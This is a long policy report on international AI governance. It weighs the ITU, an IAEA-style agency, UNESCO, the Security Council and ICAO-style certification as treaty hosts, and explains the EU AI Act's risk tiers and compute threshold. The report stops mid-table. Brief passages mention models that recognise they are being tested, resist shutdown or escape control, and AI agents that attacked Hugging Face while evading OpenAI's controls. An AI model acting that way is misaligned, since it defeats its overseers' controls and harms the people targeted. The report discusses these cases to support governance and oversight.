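The expert group's report went to the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha, which ran from 9 to 27 November 2026. Two days before the conference opened, a group of African countries submitted a proposal on the review of the ITRs, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. The EU had already decided to oppose both a new treaty conference and any substantive revision of the ITRs. It supports the ITU's work on AI, but only within the ITU's existing mandate, according to the Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026).

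On AI, the 179 states that attended agreed to promote secure and interoperable use, support international standards and good practice, and help developing countries build skills (Gibson, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, 2026). The published priorities do not include red lines, limits on frontier models or an AI treaty. Delegates were willing to enter new fields, and adopted the ITU's first resolution on lunar exploration (Arete News, *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications*, 2026).

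The fate of the ITRs is less clear. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that the ITU's closing announcement does not explain how members settled the dispute, and that only authorised users can read the provisional texts. Of the states that attended, 158 signed those texts. Even if members did agree to a new treaty conference, the announced priorities give no sign that it would deal with AI safety. The next regular Plenipotentiary Conference is due in 2030.

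### A new treaty under the ITU

Instead of changing the ITRs, states could negotiate a separate AI treaty at a conference convened by the ITU. Gregory Francis, a consultant to technology companies, pointed out in *The UN's AI Leadership* (CircleID, 2024) that the ITU can call treaty-making conferences. He saw this as a risk because many governments might slow AI down until they felt ready for it. Supporters of a safety treaty would probably see such a delay as an advantage, at least for frontier models.

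The Tampere Convention, which makes it easier to bring telecoms equipment into disaster areas, is a modest precedent. A conference held in Finland with the ITU's support adopted it in 1998. It took more than six years to enter into force, although it was uncontroversial and clearly about telecommunications.

AI safety fits the ITU's purposes much less well. The first article of its Constitution confines it to telecommunications, and members have argued since the late 1990s about how far that extends to the internet. Training a frontier model inside a data centre involves very little telecommunication. Members could amend the Constitution to cover it, but they would need a two-thirds vote and then ratifications before they started on the AI treaty itself.

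The amendment would be unnecessary if the General Assembly negotiated the treaty and the ITU only supplied the secretariat, much as the UN Environment Programme does for the Montreal Protocol. The treaty's authority would then come from its own parties. The ITU's members would still have to approve this role, and some might oppose the treaty. Under this arrangement, the ITU would contribute office space, staff and experience of large conferences, which other organisations could also provide.

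### ITU standards inside another treaty

The ITU would be more useful as a supplier of technical rules. A treaty negotiated elsewhere would oblige states to make developers test their models, and an annex would name the ITU standard that describes how. The standard, otherwise voluntary, would become compulsory for the treaty's purposes. The EU does something comparable with its harmonised standards, which give companies a recognised way to show that they comply with a law.

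The ITU's own treaties differ on whether referring to a voluntary standard makes it binding. The Radio Regulations make some ITU Recommendations binding by incorporating a particular version. If engineers revise the standard, the old version continues to bind states until a radio conference adopts the new one. Under the International Telecommunication Regulations, by contrast, a reference to a Recommendation does not give it the same legal status as the treaty. Drafters of an AI treaty would have to choose between a fixed version of a standard, which could be years out of date, and automatic updates.

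The most relevant standard so far is Recommendation F.748.44, adopted in March 2025. It covers benchmarks for foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. A benchmark is a set of scored test questions or tasks, and a common one would let laboratories compare results. Stokel-Walker reports that the standard's supporters call it the first of its kind and are turning it into a working test system. At the ITU's summit in July 2026, they launched an international initiative to develop the system further.

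Even with a shared benchmark, governments would have to decide which score is unacceptable and what happens to a model that gets it. They would also have to trust the tests, though a model may recognise that it is being tested. A general benchmark of abilities may reveal little about whether a model will resist shutdown or help someone make a weapon, so a safety treaty would need more specialised tests.

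Politics may be a bigger obstacle. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed institute, leads the evaluation work, and Chinese experts lead a new ITU group on AI in robots and other physical machines. China has these roles because it has put more effort into the ITU than Western countries have. Arnaud Taddei of the American chip company Broadcom, who chairs the ITU's security study group, complained in July that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. China's leading role doesn't make the tests bad, but American officials who reject global AI rules are unlikely to accept a compulsory test unless American laboratories help to rewrite it.

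The ITU's work on AI agents relates more closely to the incidents of summer 2026. On 9 July it launched a focus group, a temporary body that gathers experts before formal standards work begins. The group is to develop ways to recognise an AI agent, keep it within agreed limits and hold it answerable to the people it acts for, according to The Next Web's *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (2026). Huawei, China Mobile, the French company Thales and the French and South Korean governments back the work. The group planned to meet first in Paris in November and then in Geneva in January. It will probably produce recommendations that companies don't have to follow.

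The ITU's security study group is also working on threats from agents and on managing their identities. An identity standard could help a company like Hugging Face identify whose agents were attacking it, if websites and developers widely required credentials. It would not have prevented the attack, because those agents were already evading OpenAI's controls. But it could still support a treaty duty to report incidents, since investigators first need to know which developer to ask.

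### Could the ITU run a treaty?

The ITU has the membership and much of the technical staff that a treaty host would need. It has more than 470 AI standards and related publications out or in development, according to the ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). However, many of the standards the report describes have little to do with safety and are about using AI in telecoms networks, measuring its environmental impact or compressing images. The ITU also helps run the secretariat of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its yearly conference, AI for Good, and a related forum drew over 12,000 participants from 177 countries in July 2026, according to the ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). Small states that lack an embassy in most capitals already have contacts at the ITU.

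The ITU has no inspectors and very little power over a state that breaks the rules. Lamanauskas told an interviewer that enforcement mostly belongs to national governments and that the ITU's job is to help them. Even the Radio Regulations depend on governments for enforcement. When satellites suffer interference, a board of twelve elected experts can examine the case and ask the responsible government to stop it. In 2024 the board asked Russia to end interference with European satellites. The interference appeared to come from Russian territory, but Russia denied responsibility, and the board had no power to impose a fine or other penalty. Radio engineers can at least locate a transmitter from outside the country, but a hidden AI training run gives off no comparable signal. Inspectors would therefore need access to data centres, and the ITU has no experience of obtaining such access.

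Funding would also be a problem. In March 2026, the ITU's secretariat asked for more money for its existing AI activities, while the EU's position for Doha was that the unit used to calculate members' contributions should not increase. A treaty would need its own budget, funded by its parties.

Critics also worry about the influence of industry. In July the ITU's leadership helped launch a Global Commission to spread the benefits of AI. Its more than forty members include heads of state, UN officials, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. An open letter criticized the commission for having no members from civil society or universities. The commission cannot make rules, so its membership matters less than that of the study groups. Companies belong in those groups because they know how the systems work, but a treaty body that decides whether a company's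 model is safe would need to be more independent of them.

An AI treaty hosted by the ITU would be drawn into the old dispute over the ITU's role in the internet. The Internet Society accepts ITU studies of AI within the ITU's technical remit but opposes new treaty talks on the ITRs. After the 2024 standards assembly, the DNS Research Federation worried that the ITU would duplicate work under way elsewhere. Governments that fear state control of the internet might therefore oppose an AI treaty because the ITU hosted it, even if they liked its contents. Choosing the ITU could also attract states that have long wanted it to do more, but few of them have frontier developers to regulate.

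The ITU's leaders are not asking to host the treaty. Lamanauskas called binding global frameworks essentially unachievable for now, and expected national rules with effects abroad and company policies applied to users everywhere to fill the gap. Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of the ITU's standards bureau, argued at the same summit that standards are the most practical place to start. Both men work for an organisation that produces standards, which may partly explain their views. But neither view rules out a treaty negotiated elsewhere that uses the ITU's test methods and agent identities and leaves inspection and penalties to a body with the power to carry them out.

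## Which other institutions could host or run a treaty?

Several organisations can share the work of running a treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), for example, has no secretariat of its own. The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities, the UN's disarmament office supports the treaty's review conferences, and the Security Council decides how to respond to serious violations. An AI treaty could similarly take its technical standards from the ITU and give its other tasks to bodies better suited to them.

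### The jobs to fill

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that international bodies could perform. Four concern research and access: studying AI safety, building scientific consensus, developing frontier AI and giving people access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips.

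UN agencies compiled a similar list in the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024). They concluded that no single arrangement suits every function and recommended continuing with a network of existing bodies. The ITU and UNESCO led the group that wrote the paper, and neither had much reason to recommend a powerful new rival. But the table shows that earlier treaties support the paper's basic point.

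| Job | Who does it in other fields | Who might do it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | The UN's scientific panel on AI |
| Rule-making | Parties to the Montreal Protocol | A conference of the parties |
| Technical standards | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), with industry experts | The ITU and other standards bodies, with national AI safety institutes |
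| Certification | National aviation authorities, which ICAO audits | National AI regulators, audited by an international body |
| Inspection | IAEA; Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | A new inspectorate |
| Response to violations | Security Council; states that close their markets | The treaty's parties, and the Security Council in extreme cases |
| Sharing of benefits | IAEA technical assistance; Gavi, which funds vaccines | An international fund or partnership |

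Some of these jobs fit together better than others. Ho and colleagues would let one organisation set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. They would keep scientific assessment in a separate commission, because governments might press its experts to adjust their findings. A public-private partnership would provide access to AI, though it might struggle to spread useful systems without also spreading dangerous ones.

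The drawback of dividing the work is that a warning from the scientists achieves nothing unless the rule-making body acts on it. The treaty would have to specify who must respond to whom, and by when.

### How the options compare

| Option | Legal basis | Voting rule | Expertise | Powers | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New agency like the IAEA | Its own treaty | IAEA: usually a majority of a 35-seat board | Must recruit it | Inspection, where states have accepted it | IAEA: under four years from proposal to legal existence |
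| Conference of the parties with a small secretariat | The AI treaty | The parties choose; often consensus | Mostly borrowed | Can review and update the treaty | As long as the treaty takes |
| Office in the UN Secretariat | UN Charter and General Assembly decisions | Assembly majority; two thirds on the budget | Small staff, with access to UN agencies | Administrative support | About a year |
| UNESCO | Its constitution and a new convention | Two thirds of its General Conference to adopt a convention | Ethics, education and science | No AI inspectors | Anti-doping treaty: just over three years |
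| Security Council | UN Charter | Nine of fifteen votes and no veto | No technical AI staff | Can bind every UN member and impose sanctions | Weeks, if the permanent members agree |
| Body founded outside the UN | An agreement among its founders | The founders choose | Depends on the founders | Those its members grant, plus control of their markets | From months to several years |

The fastest options either have little authority or depend on agreement among the major powers. An agency could combine expertise with inspection, but governments would first have to agree to create and fund it.

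### What the IAEA can do

In a speech to the General Assembly in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed the agency that became the IAEA. Governments would contribute nuclear material to it, and it would make the material available for peaceful uses. The United States and a small group of other countries drafted a statute, and the Soviet Union later joined the talks. A conference at UN headquarters adopted the text in October 1956, and it entered into force in July 1957. The agency is independent but reports to the General Assembly and, where necessary, to the Security Council.

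The statute lets the agency inspect projects that it assists and other nuclear activities that states ask it to check, but it does not oblige every member to accept inspections. Most of the agency's inspection work came later from the NPT, which entered into force in 1970 and required parties without nuclear weapons to sign inspection agreements with the agency. By 2024, 182 states had signed comprehensive agreements of this kind, according to the United Nations.

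Governments could follow the same order with AI, first founding an agency that gives technical help and inspects data centres when the host government invites it, then making inspection compulsory through a later treaty. This would give the agency time to train inspectors, but a state with something to hide would not invite them. The NPT also exempted the five recognised nuclear powers from compulsory inspection. An AI treaty that exempted the leading AI powers would leave most of the world's frontier training outside compulsory inspection.

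If a state breaks its inspection agreement, the IAEA's board can demand that it comply, report it to the Security Council and the General Assembly, and cut off assistance. If the board recommends it, the agency's General Conference, where every member has a seat, can also suspend the state's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. Neither body can impose fines or economic sanctions.

The membership rule for the International Atomic Energy Agency's board could suit AI. Each year the outgoing board gives seats to the ten members it judges most advanced in nuclear technology, along with the leading country in any region those ten do not cover. All the agency's member states elect the other 22 members. A similar rule for AI would guarantee seats for the United States and China without naming them, and would make room for new AI powers as they emerged. But the board decides most questions by simple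 majority, so neither country would have a veto, which may be enough to deter both.

### The advisory body's reasons for waiting

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI considered an agency like this in 2024 and decided against recommending one. The body had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the web page for its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The members wrote in the report that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement. They also found little interest among governments in an expensive new organisation, and wanted proposals that the UN could carry out within a year.

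The members also doubted the nuclear comparison. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials that states largely control, and nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide. The members expected AI weapons to be inexpensive and hard to find. This is a fair objection to copying nuclear inspection for every use of AI, but it is weaker for frontier training, which still needs thousands of costly chips.

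The members suggested three developments that could justify starting formal talks on a stronger institution:

- the prospect that someone will develop an AI system that people cannot control or contain;
- the use of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state;
- signs that superintelligence is emerging.

If governments created an agency, it could set safety standards, investigate incidents, verify compliance and coordinate emergency responses. The members also warned that governments that wait for a threat to appear may respond too late.

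The case for an agency is stronger in 2026. The UN's scientific panel has since reported that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, so the risk of an uncontrollable system is harder to dismiss. There is less evidence of untraceable systems. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face evaded OpenAI's controls, but investigators could tell whose they were.

Political support has also grown. Singapore's foreign minister cited the IAEA as one possible model, and the leaders and ministers who signed the Finnish-Norwegian call want to explore an institution that could make verification possible. Anthropic has proposed a global AI body, and both MIRI's draft treaty and Finke's proposal would create new organisations. But no government appears to have put forward a draft statute for an agency. The United States, which has the most frontier companies, rejects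 global control of superintelligence, so the advisers' doubt about political appetite still applies there.

### A small secretariat inside the UN

The advisory body recommended a small AI office in the UN Secretariat rather than an agency. The office would report to the Secretary-General, support the scientific panel and the policy dialogue, and help UN agencies coordinate their work on AI. In January 2025 the UN opened an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which does some of this.

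An office in the UN Secretariat could service a treaty if the parties made the decisions. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime does much the same for the UN Convention against Corruption. It prepares the meetings and supports a system in which countries review one another's compliance. Governments could use a similar arrangement for a modest AI treaty, to collect incident reports and publish each country's progress. However, the staff would work for the Secretary-General, and the treaty would compete for money with the rest of the UN's work.

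The parties would also need a workable voting rule. Parties to the UN climate convention have never agreed on one, so they take most decisions by consensus, which lets a few reluctant governments delay the others. An AI treaty should include its voting rule in the text, before anyone knows which countries will lose the early votes.

### Could UNESCO host it?

UNESCO has more experience with AI than most UN agencies, because it helps governments put its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics into practice. Its General Conference can also adopt treaties by a two-thirds vote.

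UNESCO's 2005 convention against doping in sport is a useful precedent for updating technical rules. The World Anti-Doping Agency, a private foundation, updates the list of banned substances every year. Its changes automatically become part of the treaty unless two thirds of the parties object within 45 days, and a state that disagrees can opt out. An AI treaty could let a technical body update a compute threshold in the same way. If efficiency improves at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the threshold would become about three times less strict between yearly updates, compared with 81 times over the ITU's four-year cycle.

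A treaty could borrow this procedure without making UNESCO its host. UNESCO has no inspectors for AI laboratories and little experience of testing frontier models. The United States is also due to leave the organisation at the end of December 2026. It could still join a UNESCO treaty as a non-member, just as it remained a party to the World Heritage Convention after leaving UNESCO in 1984. But a government that has just left UNESCO is unlikely to want it to oversee American AI companies.

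### The Security Council

The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose duties on every member state without waiting for ratification. It has occasionally used this power to make general rules. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it required all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism. In 2004 it required them to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups.

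A similar resolution could require every country to license large AI data centres or report serious incidents. The Security Council can also set up a team of inspectors, as it did after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons.

But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto on the Security Council. They accepted the 2004 resolution partly because it targeted terrorists and left their own arsenals alone. They would probably prefer AI rules that likewise restricted small groups and countries without frontier companies, while leaving the leading powers free to race each other. Other governments could fairly object to fifteen states legislating for 193. The Council would be better suited to handling serious violations that a treaty's inspectors had already found, although a permanent member could still block action against itself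 or an ally.

### Certifying regulators instead of companies

Governments could also enforce rules through trade, with much less help from the Security Council. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify national regulators. Companies would answer to the regulator in their own country.

The system would work in four steps:

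1. Governments agree on minimum safety standards for companies and data centres.
2. Each country puts those standards into law and gives a regulator the means to enforce them.
3. The international organisation checks both the law and the regulator, and certifies the country if they are good enough.
4. Certified countries refuse to import products that use AI from uncertified countries, and may also refuse to export advanced chips to them.

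A country might also have to enforce the trade restrictions to keep its certificate. That would partly solve a common problem with sanctions, which is that each government would rather leave the cost of punishing a violator to others. A government that failed to act would risk its own access to the market. But if one very large economy left, other countries might decide that the restrictions were no longer worth the cost.

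Trager and colleagues suggest requiring licences for frontier models trained above a threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The training run in the earlier example, which used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on ten thousand chips, would need all three licences. The company would have to describe the project to its national regulator in advance, and the company or an outside evaluator would assess the risks. The run could go ahead if the regulator was satisfied, whereas MIRI's draft treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

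Leaving inspection to national regulators also protects trade secrets. The United States would be more willing to show an unreleased model to its own officials than to an international team that included Chinese experts. Smaller countries without a regulator could ask the international organisation to inspect companies for them. But a national regulator may be reluctant to restrain an important domestic company, so the auditors would have to look at how the regulator handles real cases as well as what the country's law requires.

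### What aviation can teach

ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, is the closest working model. Its auditors examine whether a country can properly oversee its airlines, aircraft, airports and air traffic services. They can demand information about particular parts of the safety system and announce a "significant safety concern" if they find a serious weakness.

Other countries decide how to respond to a poor ICAO audit, and ICAO itself does not close anyone's airspace. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration carries out its own assessments and can prohibit a country's airlines if that country falls short of ICAO standards. China recognises foreign flight crew licences only if they were issued under standards at least as strict as ICAO's. Audits can also lead to help. After auditors found problems in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, ICAO staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine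 and the United States trained local officials.

AI regulators would find this harder to copy. Aviation authorities inspect well-understood machines against established standards, whereas nobody can yet certify that a frontier model is safe. A country can refuse to let an airliner land, but users there can still reach a model over the internet or, if its developer has released the weights, download a copy. The United Nations advisers add that civilian aircraft are easier to separate from military ones than civilian AI is from military AI. The white paper also cautions against applying aviation, shipping or nuclear audits to AI without allowing for how widely AI development is spread.

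Most countries can exclude a foreign airline without much damage to their own economies, but if the United States refused to join, certified countries would have to give up American AI models and perhaps many products made with their help. They could start with a narrower rule, such as refusing certain frontier models in public services, but that would put less pressure on the United States.

Certification would be quicker to start than most treaties. Certified countries could enforce the restrictions through their own laws, and Trager and colleagues think governments could agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a summit. Writing the standards would take longer. Trager and colleagues are unsure whether the organisation should belong to the UN, because the major powers have less in common on AI than on aviation. Alternatives include a non-profit like ICANN, which coordinates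 internet domain names, and a partnership between governments, companies and civil society.

The Financial Action Task Force, a money-laundering watchdog that the G7 founded in 1989 without a treaty, is another precedent outside the UN. Its members assess one another's laws and how well they work, and it lists countries with weak controls. Countries outside it often follow its standards too, partly because banks are wary of doing business with countries that have a bad reputation. An AI body could use the same pressure, but only if enough companies and investors took its judgments seriously.

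### Using the AI safety institutes

Several governments already employ experts who test frontier models. In November 2024 the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and four others launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to compare methods and run joint tests. At the end of 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

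The network would be a good source of test methods and trained staff for a treaty. It has practical knowledge that the ITU and UNESCO mostly lack, and American participation would make its tests easier for Washington to accept. But it is a forum for cooperation among government bodies and was not established by a treaty. It has no authority to demand access to a company's model or to punish a country. China is not a member, so Chinese developers would have reason to distrust a standard the network wrote alone.

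### China's new organisation

The newest possible host is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. China proposed it on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026), and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. According to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026), they included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African states and twelve Asian states. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

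China's legislature voted to ratify the world AI cooperation agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* reports 38 founding members and says China was the first to approve the agreement. The organisation is still preparing for full operations.

WAICO went from proposal to signature in less than a year, which shows that governments can create an AI organisation quickly when its founders want similar things and accept few restrictions. Its first priority will be to help developing countries build AI skills and gain access to the technology, according to Yicai's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). It will also match countries' needs with suppliers and support the UN's role in governing AI. The article describes WAICO as a platform for cooperation that will not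 put unnecessary limits on its members' AI development. That makes membership more attractive, but it also makes WAICO a poor candidate to inspect or restrict frontier laboratories.

WAICO is also politically lopsided, as neither the United States nor any EU country was among the first 37 signatories. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) presents it as an attempt to shape AI governance outside the UN. China stresses its loyalty to the UN Charter, and Guterres attended the signing. He called WAICO a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that Xi Jinping proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

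WAICO could join the UN system later, as the International Organization for Migration did in 2016 after governments founded it outside the UN in 1951. But a formal link to the UN would not provide WAICO with inspectors or persuade Western governments to join it. Villalobos and Maas described the danger of having one treaty on safety led by the West and another on access led by China. That seems more plausible now that China has an organisation of its own.

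Kazakhstan signed both the WAICO agreement and the Finnish-Norwegian call for control of frontier models, so the split is not complete. A safety treaty could use such overlaps by letting WAICO provide training and access to AI, while inspections were handled by a separate body that American and European governments also trusted. China might accept a division that gave its organisation a recognised role, but it would also have to open its frontier developers to outside checks, which WAICO's published plans do not require.

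## How does the EU AI Act's risk-based approach work?

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the most detailed set of AI rules that already binds a group of countries. It applies directly in all 27 member states, and to companies elsewhere if they sell AI in the EU or if people in the EU use what their systems produce. Under the Act's risk-based approach, duties become heavier as the expected harm grows.

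The Act has two sets of rules. One applies to AI systems, meaning products such as a chatbot or a CV scanner, and depends mainly on what people use them for. The other applies to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which companies build into many products.

### Four levels for uses of AI

A single recruitment agency could use AI at all four of the Act's risk levels. Software that reads applicants' emotions from their faces during a video interview would be illegal. A program that ranks their CVs would be high-risk and subject to detailed safety rules. For a chatbot that answers questions about the vacancy, the main duty would be to tell users that they are talking to a machine. A spam filter on the agency's email would be subject to almost no duties.

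Article 5 bans ten practices. Nobody may sell or use AI that manipulates people into seriously harmful decisions, exploits weaknesses such as age or disability, or scores people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. The article also bans using AI to predict crimes from a person's profile alone or to build face databases by scraping photographs from the internet. Employers and schools may not use AI to read emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may use biometric data to infer a person's religion, politics or sexual orientation. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except in cases such as searching for a missing person.

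The last two bans cover AI that generates sexual images of real people without their consent and AI that generates child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added them to the Act, and they apply from 2 December 2026. A company breaks these rules if it designs a system to generate such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from its system and it has not taken reasonable precautions.

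**High-risk systems.** Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The product rule concerns products that already need an outside safety check under EU law, such as many medical devices. It covers AI that is itself such a product or helps to keep one safe. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections.

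A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Its provider, the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, must document why it is exempt and register it. Systems that profile people never qualify for the exemption.

Article 50 requires providers to let people know when they are dealing with AI and to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it. The same applies to AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility. These transparency duties can also apply to high-risk systems.

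The remaining systems have no specific safety duties under the Act. Companies must take steps to help their staff understand AI, and can sign voluntary codes of conduct.

### A recruitment tool from classification to inspection

Suppose a software company wants to sell a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The tool is high-risk because Annex III lists systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. It doesn't qualify for the exemption because it predicts how well people will perform at work, which is profiling. A tool that only removed duplicate applications might qualify.

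Article 9 requires the company to run a risk management process throughout the product's life. It must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. The obvious danger here is that the tool will discriminate. If an employer mostly hired men in the past, a tool that learned from those decisions may rank men higher. The company would have to examine its data for such biases and test the tool against measures set in advance. It may process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin, to find and correct a bias, but only under strict safeguards.

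It must also write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, give employers instructions, and design the tool so that a person can override its rankings.

The company must then complete a conformity assessment, which checks that a product meets legal requirements before it is sold or used. For a recruitment tool, the company does this itself. It compares its quality management, documentation and design process with the Act's requirements, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark that appears on many European products, and registers the tool in an EU database. Of the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an independent assessor. The company must repeat the assessment if it later makes a substantial change to the tool.

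The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't give a figure. It leaves such details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A company may choose not to follow the standard, but must then show compliance another way.

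An employer that buys the tool must assign competent staff to oversee it, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell workers and applicants that the tool is in use. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision.

Once the tool is on sale, a national market surveillance authority supervises it. The company must monitor how the tool performs and normally report serious incidents within 15 days. These include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so systematic discrimination could count. The authority can demand documents and training data, and the source code if other checks are not enough. It can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the tool. Because the company assesses its own product before the sale, applicants depend heavily on how actively the authority supervises it afterwards.

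### Rules for general-purpose models

The model inside a recruitment tool may also be able to write software or explain chemistry. Its provider cannot predict everything customers will do with it, so rules based on use would not cover some dangers. The Act therefore places duties directly on the model's provider.

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on their models the information they need, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of most free, open-source models don't have to prepare the documentation. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

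The most advanced models carry additional duties because of systemic risk, which in the Act means a risk of large-scale harm that comes from their capabilities. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must:

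- evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack.

The provider can release the model without a licence or prior approval. In this respect, the Act is much less restrictive than the licensing systems that Trager and colleagues or Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose.

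### The compute threshold

Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can check its position in advance with the usual estimate of six times the parameters times the training tokens. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is below the threshold. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens is almost four times above it:

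6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

These figures roughly match two Llama models that Meta released in 2024. The example run from earlier sections, at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would also fall below the threshold, so the company would have only the basic duties. The legal count includes all computation that improves the model before release, including fine-tuning, so the total can be higher than this estimate, which covers only the main training run.

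A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is comparably capable or influential, based on factors such as test results, the size and quality of the training data, and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a large impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

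The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a legal measure that the European Parliament or the Council (which represents the member governments) can block within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. This is much quicker than amending the Act. The Omnibus did not change the figure, but it will need revision if training keeps becoming more efficient. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a developer could now use about 6 × 10²³ FLOP to match a model that needed 10²⁵ in June 2024. Developers at the frontier also tend to use more compute each year, so the threshold probably still catches most of the leading models while missing some that would have led the field in 2024.

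### The Code of Practice

Article 55 doesn't specify how to evaluate a model or how much risk is too much. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides some of this detail. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the one on safety and security is only for those whose models pose systemic risk.

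Companies that sign the safety chapter must describe how they measure each systemic risk and when they would consider it acceptable. They send the AI Office a report on each new model and, in many cases, let outside evaluators test it. The code sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents, including two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The companies themselves choose how much risk to accept, although the AI Office can challenge their choice.

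The code is voluntary. A provider can use it to show that it meets its duties under the Act, provided the European Commission has assessed the code as adequate. In the Omnibus, however, the European Parliament and Council said such codes have "limited legal effect". Following a code does not create the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would. A provider that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must show the Commission that it complies by other means. The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed.

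### What the Act leaves out

The Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company runs them. The EU's founding treaties make national security the responsibility of the member states. If someone also uses a military system for a civilian purpose, the Act applies to that use.

The Act also excludes models and systems built solely for scientific research. A broader exclusion covers research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The systemic-risk rules limit this exclusion somewhat, because a developer must notify the Commission of a very large model before releasing it. The exclusion still matters for loss of control, since a dangerous model could cause harm inside the developer's laboratory or escape during a test.

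### What applies in December 2026

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its rules were to take effect later, in stages. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules just before they would have started to apply. The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies they needed.

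| Rules | Apply from | In force on 5 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026 | Yes |
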